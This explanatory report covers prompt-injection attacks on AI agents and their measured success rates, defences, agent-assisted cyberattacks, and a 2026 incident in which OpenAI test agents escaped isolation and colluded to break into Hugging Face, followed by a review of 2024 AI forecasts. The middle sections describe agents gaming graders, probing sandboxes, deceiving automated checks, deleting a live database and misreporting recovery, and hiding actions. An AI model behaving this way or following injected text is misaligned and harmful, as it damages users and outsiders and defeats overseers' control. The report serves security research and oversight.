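Attackers have also started to put injections on public websites. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes searches for them by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Some were pranks, such as asking the AI to write like a bird. Others were meant to steal passwords for online services or delete files, and one contained full details for a PayPal payment. Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Neither company found a sophisticated campaign, and finding an injection on a web page doesn't show that any agent obeyed it.

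### What happens when hundreds of people try?

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, has run the largest public competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, which ran for four weeks in spring 2025 and covered 22 models. A blog post from Towards AI reports that nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attacks, and that nearly all the agents were compromised within 10 to 100 attempts. These results are weak evidence about injection alone, because participants could also type attacks directly into the chat.

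A later competition tested only indirect attacks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final answer. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

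The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in every scenario. More capable models weren't reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

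In the follow-up test, the 44 attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5, the strongest model, also worked on other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. This suggests a weakness in how LLMs in general learn to follow instructions, not just a mistake by one company.

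The competition made attacks easier than they usually are in practice, because participants saw the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker often has to guess both. But each participant could place only one piece of text and couldn't respond to what the agent did next.

### How vulnerable are the 2026 models?

The newest figures come from the public tracker that Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report some of its results. The other figures in this table come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports an earlier Gray Swan test.

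| Model | Attacks succeed within 15 attempts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | September |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | September |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | September |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | December |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | December |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | December |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | December |

The two tests may use different attacks, so the table can't show whether Fable 5.1 is safer than Gemini 4 Argon. In the December test, Anthropic's models came just behind the two Gemini 4 models. The gap between these models and the weakest is far too large to be explained by differences in the attacks. Kimi and Nemotron both have open weights, so a company that runs one itself has to add its own protection.

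Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public tests and controls what it publishes. It also does private testing for AI companies and developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. These ties are a possible conflict of interest, though Nvidia's Nemotron had the worst injection result in the coverage.

Scores can also change even when the model doesn't. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's July report that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. By September the figure was 4.8%. The set of attacks now included 670 new ones, and some requests went to an older model. A low score therefore shows resistance to a particular set of attacks, and new attacks can raise it within weeks.

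### A small chance, many times

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is:

$$P=1-(1-p)^k$$

At 0.1% per attempt, an attacker has about a 1% chance of success in 10 attempts, 10% in 100 and 63% in 1,000. This formula assumes the attempts are independent, which they aren't in real tests. The next table compares its predictions with measured results, including older ones from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from VentureBeat, which reported a test of Opus 4.6 controlling a computer through its screen.

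| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |

The formula is fairly accurate for 10 or 15 attempts but greatly overestimates the attacker's chance of success over 100 or more. Some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so an attacker who has already failed 50 times is probably facing one of the hard ones.

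But an attacker with access to the same model can privately try thousands of texts and send only one that works. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A success rate of 0.1% therefore measures how hard it is to find a working attack. An attacker who finds one and sends it to a thousand similar assistants could hijack hundreds of them.

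### Defences and what they cost

AI companies can train a model to ignore injected instructions. OpenAI built an attacking model, GPT-Red, and trained it against models that earned rewards for resisting it and finishing their original tasks. In one test, GPT-Red got the AI running a real vending machine to cut an item's price to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). After training on such attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI found no loss of ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals.

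The improvement was much smaller against attacks from other people. In the Gray Swan results that Schneier quotes, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times over.

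Filters are separate programs that check what the agent reads for injections or check its planned actions for danger. A list of forbidden phrases is a poor filter because attackers can reword their text. Trained filters work better. Anthropic's filters reduced a particularly strong automated attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 in coding tasks from 56.87% of attempts to 12.80%. But with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of them.

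One safeguard can also weaken another. To prevent misuse for cyberattacks, Fable 5.1 has a filter that passes suspicious requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the test without injection filters, attacks succeeded only on requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and none succeeded on the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The attacks in those requests may have been easier to resist, but the older model was a weak point.

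Developers often test filters only against attacks they already know. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) instead tested five defences on AgentDojo tasks by offering people cash prizes for beating them. The attackers got past the defences 100% of the time, according to SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*.

Limiting an agent's permissions can prevent harm even if the LLM follows an attacker's instructions. Under the "Agents Rule of Two," an agent should do at most two of these things: process untrusted content, access sensitive systems, and make changes or send information outside. In the email example, the company could let the assistant read messages and search files but not send anything. That would stop the leak, but the assistant could no longer answer customers. According to SC Media, companies have abandoned trials of agents because the restrictions made the agents useless.

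A less drastic option is to ask the user before each risky action. The employee would probably notice a request to send a contract to a stranger. But if the assistant asks fifty times a day, people may start approving requests without reading them. The question also has to come from the scaffold and show the real recipient and attachment, because a hijacked LLM could misdescribe the action. Checking afterwards is less useful, since the final answer may hide the attack and few people will read a long record of tool calls.

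### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, tries to restore the separation that parameterised queries give a database. It uses two LLMs and an ordinary program:

- The first LLM sees the user's request but none of the outside content. It writes the plan as a short piece of code.
- The second LLM reads the outside content and extracts what the plan needs, such as a date or an address. It can't use any tools.
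- The program runs the plan, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against fixed rules.

If the employee asks for a summary of the morning's email, the plan has only two steps: reading the messages and summarising them. The hidden passage can't add a step that searches for the contract, because the LLM that writes the plan never sees the passage. If a plan does involve sending a file, the rules can block sending it to an address that came from a stranger's email, or ask the user to approve sending it there.

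In its developers' tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. Completing about one-twelfth fewer tasks is a small loss for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the LLM recognising an attack.

The guarantee has limits. An attacker can still corrupt the summary by putting false information in an email. The design also works poorly when the plan depends on what the agent reads, as when a user asks it to follow the setup instructions on a website. Someone has to write the rules for every tool, too. According to SC Media, no mainstream agent used CaMeL or a similar design in August 2026.

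### Can developers solve the problem or only contain it?

David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. Developers should therefore assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage with ordinary software that restricts what the agent can do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for an LLM. OpenAI also said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

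The main evidence for optimism comes from browser agents. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios when Anthropic's safeguards were on. In September, Fable 5.1 also had no failures in 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. Both models did much better than those of 2025.

But zero failures in 110 scenarios can't rule out a small risk. If 2.7% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 110 would still contain no vulnerable ones about 5% of the time. The attacks were also written against an older model, Opus 4.7, so they weren't adapted to the new model or its safeguards. The strong coding attacker had an unusual advantage because it had trained on the scenarios in its test, but its results show how much adaptation can matter.

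The two sides partly mean different things by "solved". Because an LLM has no internal boundary, nobody can guarantee that it will ignore an injection, but the failure rate could still become very low. That may be good enough for an agent that compares hotel prices. If an agent can transfer a company's money, though, a single successful attack could be very expensive, so limits outside the LLM are still necessary.

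Containment has worked so far in that SC Media knew of no large, widely recognised disaster at a company by August 2026. That may be partly because few attackers have tried seriously. SQL injection was also known for years before the attacks peaked around 2010, when websites everywhere relied on databases and few protected them. David C fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as companies add LLMs to most of their software.

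## What happens when agents are misused or misbehave?

People have used agents to break into computer systems, and agents have also done damage that nobody asked for. The two problems need different remedies. An AI company can close a hacker's account, but an agent that deletes a customer's data may be working for an honest user who gave it a reasonable task.

### Spying and crime with agents

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes suspicious activity that the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to break into organisations' systems. The group had told Claude it was a security firm doing defensive tests. It attacked about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude carried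 out 80 to 90% of the operation, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

That percentage measures only the amount of work. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Anthropic also found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, so the attackers had to check its work.

A year later, agencies were warning about much more ordinary attackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers used agents built for testing a company's own defences to attack other people's systems. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that they ran these agents on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. Some of the attacks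 put services out of action or led to break-ins.

The FBI issued a similar warning on December 5. It had seen such campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* links the warning to recent break-ins at an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database and the Agriculture Department. Officials increasingly suspect hackers affiliated with China, but US agencies have not publicly confirmed this, and China denies it.

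### What can the newest models do in tests?

Laboratory tests show what a model can do without restrictions. The UK's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and asks agents to take them over. Taking over one of its earlier networks, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

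On December 1, 2026, the institute published results from its hardest network in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The network was well protected, and its builders had not planted a way in. Both models took it over without human help in every run that finished, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the agents more initial access than intended. A real company might notice an intruder halfway through and lock it out, but at that price an attacker could afford to fail many times.

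Another evaluator found a smaller improvement. In the tests reported in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model had to find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

OpenAI calls a model's cyber abilities "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. The institute thinks its result supports this rating for both Astra models. OpenAI has also made its models harder to misuse. In its own tests of attempts to get around the rules, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusals don't stop attackers who use open models.

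### Old weaknesses, found faster

The NCSC found that most of these attackers have so far looked for weak passwords and badly configured services, not new flaws. Weaknesses that might have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long", as ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports.

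Horne's explanation means that strong passwords and installing updates promptly still stop most attacks. But this could change, because the Astra models did original security research in the institute's tests, and attackers with models that capable wouldn't have to rely on old mistakes.

Defenders use agents too. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that the NCSC used AI to search British government code in a pilot called Project DROMOS and found hundreds of possible flaws. But attackers can automate more freely. An attacker may not care if an agent crashes a hospital's server, while a hospital that lets an agent change its systems has to make sure they keep working. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the agency's Dave Chismon expects automated defence to struggle to keep up for this reason.

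Safeguards against misuse can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, an intruder entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. The company then wanted an LLM to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but commercial models refused because the records were full of real attack commands, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company instead used an open model, GLM-5.2, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

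The intruder, which Hugging Face had not yet identified, was a large group of OpenAI agents taking a test.

### Accidents and overreach

Agents have caused damage even when no one attacked them. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He reported that the agent deleted the app's live database even though he had told it to make no more changes. It then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored.

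METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and tried to hide something. The list can't show how common such behaviour is, because METR collects known cases and nobody counts all the tasks that go well.

In a British government-backed assessment in July 2026, agents acted on real people or organisations 19 times in 10 test runs, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. In the most serious case, an agent tried but failed to tamper with an open-source software project, and the researchers found no evidence of harm outside the test.

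### How OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each requires an agent to break into a practice program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It had also cut the agents off from the internet, apart from an internal store of software packages.

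| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training begin leaving notes for each other in the software store |
| June 27 | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym test, but they let the test continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI takes the store offline after agents have gained control of it and overloaded it |
| July 7 | Testing resumes with new restrictions |
| July 8 | Agents get around the restrictions and reach the internet |
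| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems, until the company locks them out |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| July 19 to 21 | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, connects it to Hugging Face and makes it public |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report. The agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software and used login details that people had left exposed online. They ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, saw some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

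The best independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

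Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't solve. No model had ever solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's tasks, but these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

Accounts of the motive differ. Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI also thought at first that the agents were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. Wijk and colleagues found that most agents had a slightly different aim, which was to learn how the scoring program worked and fool it. These agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes without using the intended flaw, but they wrongly expected the program to read the record of their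 work and fail them for it.

An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour labeled about 60 as mainly seeking information about the scoring program, and about 30 as mainly seeking task solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although it was one of the two models involved. OpenAI let them see more than a thousand unredacted records, though most seemed to lack a small part of the agent's activity. They had only six days on site, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

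### Error, cheating or an unwanted goal?

An agent makes an error when it misunderstands its task or the facts. It cheats when it satisfies the literal requirements of a test in a way the test's designers didn't intend. It pursues an unwanted goal when it works towards something that neither the user nor the test requires. All three can lead to the same deleted file or stolen password, so investigators can't tell from the damage alone which one occurred.

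| Explanation | Evidence in the agent's reasoning | Evidence from an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A false belief, such as that a live database is only a copy | The behaviour stops when the agent has the right information |
| Cheating | It recognises the intended route and chooses another to get a better score | The behaviour stops when the trick no longer improves the score |
| Unwanted goal | It makes plans that don't serve the task | The behaviour continues even when it lowers the score |

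The Hugging Face break-in was not mainly an error, since many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found none that concluded it was allowed. One agent wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Another refused to take part. A few considered telling a human, but none tried.

Cheating explains most of what happened, since the agents with unsolvable tasks had the most to gain from it. But concern for their own scores doesn't explain why some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. These agents wrote that this would help their "peers" or the "collective".

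This could be a sign of an unwanted goal or, more simply, of a habit from training. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams through an official tool, and thinks they extended this habit to agents they were never meant to contact. The models may also have mistaken each other's requests for instructions. To separate these explanations, researchers could give the same model solvable tasks, or tell it that the other agents had no authority, and see whether it still made sacrifices. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run these tests because they had no access to the internal model.

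An agent's written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, because it may leave out what actually caused a decision. These agents wrote openly about cheating, which makes the record unusually informative. They often tried to deceive automated checks but rarely seemed to try to deceive people.

### How often do agents cheat?

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) measured how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios:

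| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The model with the lowest cheating rate comes from OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face five months earlier. Google's two models have rates of 8.0% and 62.8%. Cheating therefore depends a lot on how a company trains each model, and current methods don't inevitably produce models that cheat often.

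The rates apply to Gray Swan's scenarios and may be higher or lower in other work. An agent that rarely cheats on a two-hour task could do so more often when it has days to spend on an impossible one. OpenAI found that its agents were more likely to join the ExploitGym message board the longer they were allowed to reason. NIST, the US standards agency, warned that its software could have missed some cheating in older test records, though people confirmed each case it reported.

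Even 0.8% adds up. A company that gives its agents 10,000 similar tasks a month would have about 80 cases to find.

### Why can rewards teach cheating?

In reinforcement learning, the training program often knows only whether an attempt passed the check. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at an impossible task. Seven are honest and fail, while one cheats and earns a reward of 1. With DeepSeek's formula, which scores each attempt relative to the others, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33:

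$$A_{\text{cheat}}=\frac{1-0.125}{0.33}\approx2.65\qquad A_{\text{honest}}=\frac{0-0.125}{0.33}\approx-0.38$$

Training then makes the cheating attempt more likely and the honest ones less likely. If all eight attempts had failed honestly, the model would have learned nothing. An impossible task with a faulty check can therefore teach a model to cheat but not to be honest. OpenAI hasn't said that it uses this exact formula, but any method that rewards passing the check has the same problem.

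OpenAI found real examples when it reviewed the training of the models involved. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a fault in the setup, copied the original and received a reward. Another had to set a certain time for a post on a practice website, but the website had no way to do this. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and was also rewarded. Both cheating and this kind of probing became more common as training went on.

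Besides individual tricks, models may learn a more general tendency to do whatever their grader favors. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then tested which it followed. Later versions more often did what the grader favored.

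The design is clever because behaviour that satisfies the grader in normal training usually seems to satisfy the user too, so it doesn't show which one a model is optimising for. But the experiment covers a single run of an older model, and the researchers had to plant the beliefs. It doesn't show how often a finished product would make the same choice.

Developers can remove impossible tasks and repair faulty checks, but OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it hard to catch every problem. Cheating is also hard to define. An employer would be pleased if an agent found an existing solution online and saved a week of work, but in an exam the same search would be cheating.

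### Ordinary safeguards

The usual advice resembles the rules for a new employee with access to important systems. In joint guidance, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and other governments' agencies advise against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data. The NSA, another of the agencies involved, summarises the guidance as recommending that organisations introduce agents in stages, monitor them closely and make clear who is accountable.

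Restricted permissions would have protected Lemkin's database, because an agent that can write only to a test copy can't delete the live one. Such restrictions are less certain to stop a very capable agent. OpenAI had left its test agents one narrow connection to other software, and the agents found a previously unknown flaw in it. OpenAI now plans to use several independent barriers, so that one flaw is not enough to get past them all.

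Logs help investigators after an incident, provided the agent can't change them. Of the roughly 1,300 records that Wijk and colleagues studied, at least 96 contained some false output that agents had created in small experiments. The investigators saw no agent successfully rewrite the main record. Someone also has to act on what the logs show. OpenAI received alerts on June 27 and July 5, but its incident leaders didn't realise that the agents were cooperating.

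Making an agent's actions reversible is one of the easiest protections. Lemkin got his data back because a backup existed. A backup can't undo a payment to a criminal or erase what an outsider has learned from a stolen document, so such actions need to be checked beforehand.

Human approval provides that check, and the accountants' body ICAEW notes that British researchers named human review as critical to limiting the damage in their July test. But agents can act faster than people can review them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. A second AI model can examine every action and send only the risky ones to a person. OpenAI ran its own reviewing model on records from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in its products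 could make similar attacks more than 100 times rarer. These results are early, and OpenAI ran the tests knowing what had gone wrong.

Staged release lets a company find problems with a few users before it has millions. It would not have protected Hugging Face, because the main model was still an internal prototype. Safeguards therefore have to be in place when testing begins. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC also wants organisations to be able to halt an agent quickly. This works only if someone notices the problem in time. OpenAI noticed the activity that led it to the agents six days after Hugging Face had locked them out.

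### Who is responsible?

An agent is not a legal person, so responsibility falls on the people and companies around it. In a 2024 case, Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for giving a customer a wrong answer about a refund. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. The same reasoning would probably apply to a company whose agent makes a bad booking, but this small claims decision doesn't bind other courts.

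Criminal law fits such cases poorly. The main US computer crime law punishes people who knowingly or intentionally enter a system without permission, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew the source. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In a civil case, the question could instead be whether OpenAI was careless, and the alerts it received before the attack would matter.

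New European Union product liability rules apply to software, including AI, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. People can claim compensation for a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not data used for work. A business whose agent deletes its customer database would have to rely on its contract with the supplier or on ordinary negligence law.

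## How accurate were the forecasts for 2024?

The forecasts for 2024 were mostly right about video but expected progress on agents too soon. The best-known forecast of harm, that AI-generated disinformation would be everywhere in that year's elections, was wrong.

Two publications graded their own predictions. In January 2025, MIT Technology Review's *What’s next for AI in 2025* counted three of the magazine's four predicted trends as successes. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives a grade and a one-line reason for every prediction since 2018. For the year to October 2024, it lists five hits, two partial hits and three misses. The verdicts in this table are based on the situation at the end of 2024, and some are stricter than the publications' own.

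| Forecast | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Heaven: video is the "second wave" | Right | Video models improved greatly, though the forecast set no threshold |
| Landay: big new video models | Right | Sora, Kling, Veo and Movie Gen appeared |
| Metz: OpenAI, Google, Meta and Runway let people generate video | Partly right | OpenAI and Runway did, Google gave Veo to a limited group, and Meta published only research |
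| Norvig: video takes more than a year | Partly right | The public got new models within the year, but the clips were short and silent |
| State of AI Report: a major production uses generative effects | Right | Netflix and HBO productions did |
| Semafor: agents do multistep tasks "in some scenarios" | Right | They did, but the bar was low |
| Metz: companies unveil more reliable agents | Partly right | Agents improved but still failed at most office chores |
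| Norvig: agents make reservations and plan trips | Partly right | Developers could try this with Claude from October, but it often failed |
| Luan: people can delegate any tedious computer work | Wrong | The best agent completed about a quarter of the tasks in OSWorld |
| State of AI Report: self-improving agents far surpass the best results | Wrong | No agent did so |
| State of AI Report: a generative media company is investigated over the US election | Wrong | Nobody had opened an investigation by the deadline |
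| Heikkilä: customised chatbots | Partly right | People could make them without code, but the forecast gave no measure of success |
| Heikkilä: election disinformation is everywhere | Wrong | Political deepfakes were fairly rare |
| Germanidis: a "nontrivial percentage" of online video uses video models | Uncheckable | No figure and no way to count |
| Valenzuela: one person wins an Academy Award for a whole film | Uncheckable | No date |

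### Were the self-assessments fair?

MIT Technology Review judged its video forecast fairly and its election forecast harshly, but the third success it claimed is doubtful. It wrote that its "customized chatbots" were what everyone now calls agents, although "we didn't know it yet". Its original example was a chatbot that writes property listings, which produces a text and stops, while an agent goes on to act. Some custom chatbots could connect to outside services, so the two ideas overlap, but the forecast would not have led readers in January 2024 to expect agents.

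Benaich's team judged its forecast about agents more strictly. It marked the forecast as a miss, explaining "Not yet, despite promising work on open-endedness", the study of systems that keep finding new things to learn. The team could have cited Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, as evidence that the forecast was correct.

Its other grades were sometimes generous. The prediction about an election investigation got half credit because "there's still time", although the twelve months were over. Another prediction originally said that a large AI company would buy a maker of chips for running AI models. The 2024 edition broadened this to "acquires or builds" and counted it as a hit. This seems to conflict with the audit by the State of AI Report (2026), which says the team never edits the original wording. The prediction about visual effects was a clear hit, but it didn't require the effects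 to be good. Learn Prompting's *Key Takeaways from State of AI Report 2024 and 2025 Predictions* (2024) notes that many of the effects were poorly executed.

### What came true later?

Agents that book trips arrived in 2025. OpenAI showed ChatGPT agent booking a trip on Expedia when it released the agent that July. By the end of the year, the best agent completed 72.6% of OSWorld's computer tasks, about the same share as people, so Norvig was roughly a year early. Luan's forecast of agents that could do "any tedious, day-to-day computer work" has still not come true as of December 2026, because agents at OpenAI fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers give them.

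Google opened its video models to ordinary subscribers in 2025, a year later than Metz had expected. Heikkilä's forecast of "everywhere" also fits 2026 better than 2024. By 2026, campaigns in several US states were using synthetic video, although there is still little evidence that it changed election results.

The researchers surveyed in 2023 were too cautious about at least one task. They gave even odds that AI could build a website that takes payments by 2028. AI could almost certainly do this by late 2026, when the best agents completed about half of the software tasks that take a person a week.

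Strong forms of self-improvement in AI agents remain unproven. The State of AI Report's open predictions for 2027 include an agent halving its failure rate after a month of work without a new model, and a team of AI agents beating human-led research given equal time and computing power.

### Why did video arrive first?

A video model can fail often and still be useful, because a person can pick the best clip at a glance. If only 20% of clips are good enough, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right has about an 8% chance of completing a 50-step task in which every step must succeed. The agent could also try ten times, but someone would have to check which attempt worked, and a failed attempt may already have done damage, such as buying the wrong ticket.

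In a December 2024 demonstration, Google asked its experimental web agent, Mariner, to find a cookie recipe and put the ingredients in an online shopping basket. MIT Technology Review watched it stall because it couldn't tell which flour to buy, then go back to the recipe, find the answer and continue. The recovery was impressive for an agent, but a human shopper would hardly have noticed the problem.

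Video generation was also further along than agents in January 2024, when the companies already had video prototypes. Metz was right that agents depended on better reasoning, but OpenAI's o1 brought it only in September, which left almost no time for its effect on agents to appear that year.

The video forecasts were easier to satisfy, which explains part of the pattern. A forecast of "big new models" can come true even if nobody can use the models for a film. *The State of AI Report 2024* (Benaich, 2024) described the clips from Runway, Pika and Luma as increasingly consistent but still short, and the consultancy Deloitte wrote in its forecast for 2025 that generative AI couldn't yet deliver Hollywood-level production. If Heaven had predicted usable film scenes and Norvig had predicted better scores for agents, the agent forecast would have been the more accurate one. The best score on SWE-bench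 Verified, the set of checked software problems, had reached 55% by late 2024, and OpenAI's o3 raised it to 71.7% that December.

### Capability, adoption and harm

Forecasts of capability were usually right about the direction and wrong about the date. Forecasts of adoption were harder to judge. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who also contributed to Stanford HAI's predictions, expected "mass adoption by companies" in 2024, while Bill Gates thought the mass market might be two years away, according to Axios' *2024* (2023). By October 2024, Benaich found that large companies were using ElevenLabs and Synthesia products every day, but still wrote of "future agentic applications". Neither Brynjolfsson nor Gates had given a number, so both could claim that this evidence supported their forecasts.

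Later adoption forecasts included numbers, and some clearly failed. One was that by October 2026 a major retailer would report that more than 5% of its online sales came from purchases by agents. The State of AI Report found no evidence of this. People may also resist a technology that works well enough. In 2026 the AI-made short film *Thanksgiving Day* won a public vote, but the cinema chain AMC declined to show it after a backlash.

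The forecasts of harm focused on the wrong victims. Journalists and academics worried most about voters, but the best-documented damage from deepfakes was to people who lost money or were depicted in fake sexual images. According to the blog Second Thoughts, one of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known later forecast, has also acknowledged that AI propaganda was less effective than feared. Heikkilä's less famous warning, that language models are easy to hack when they browse the web, was much more accurate.

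### How did people do with numbers?

At the end of 2024, 421 people forecast AI progress for the following year in a survey by AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld: using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
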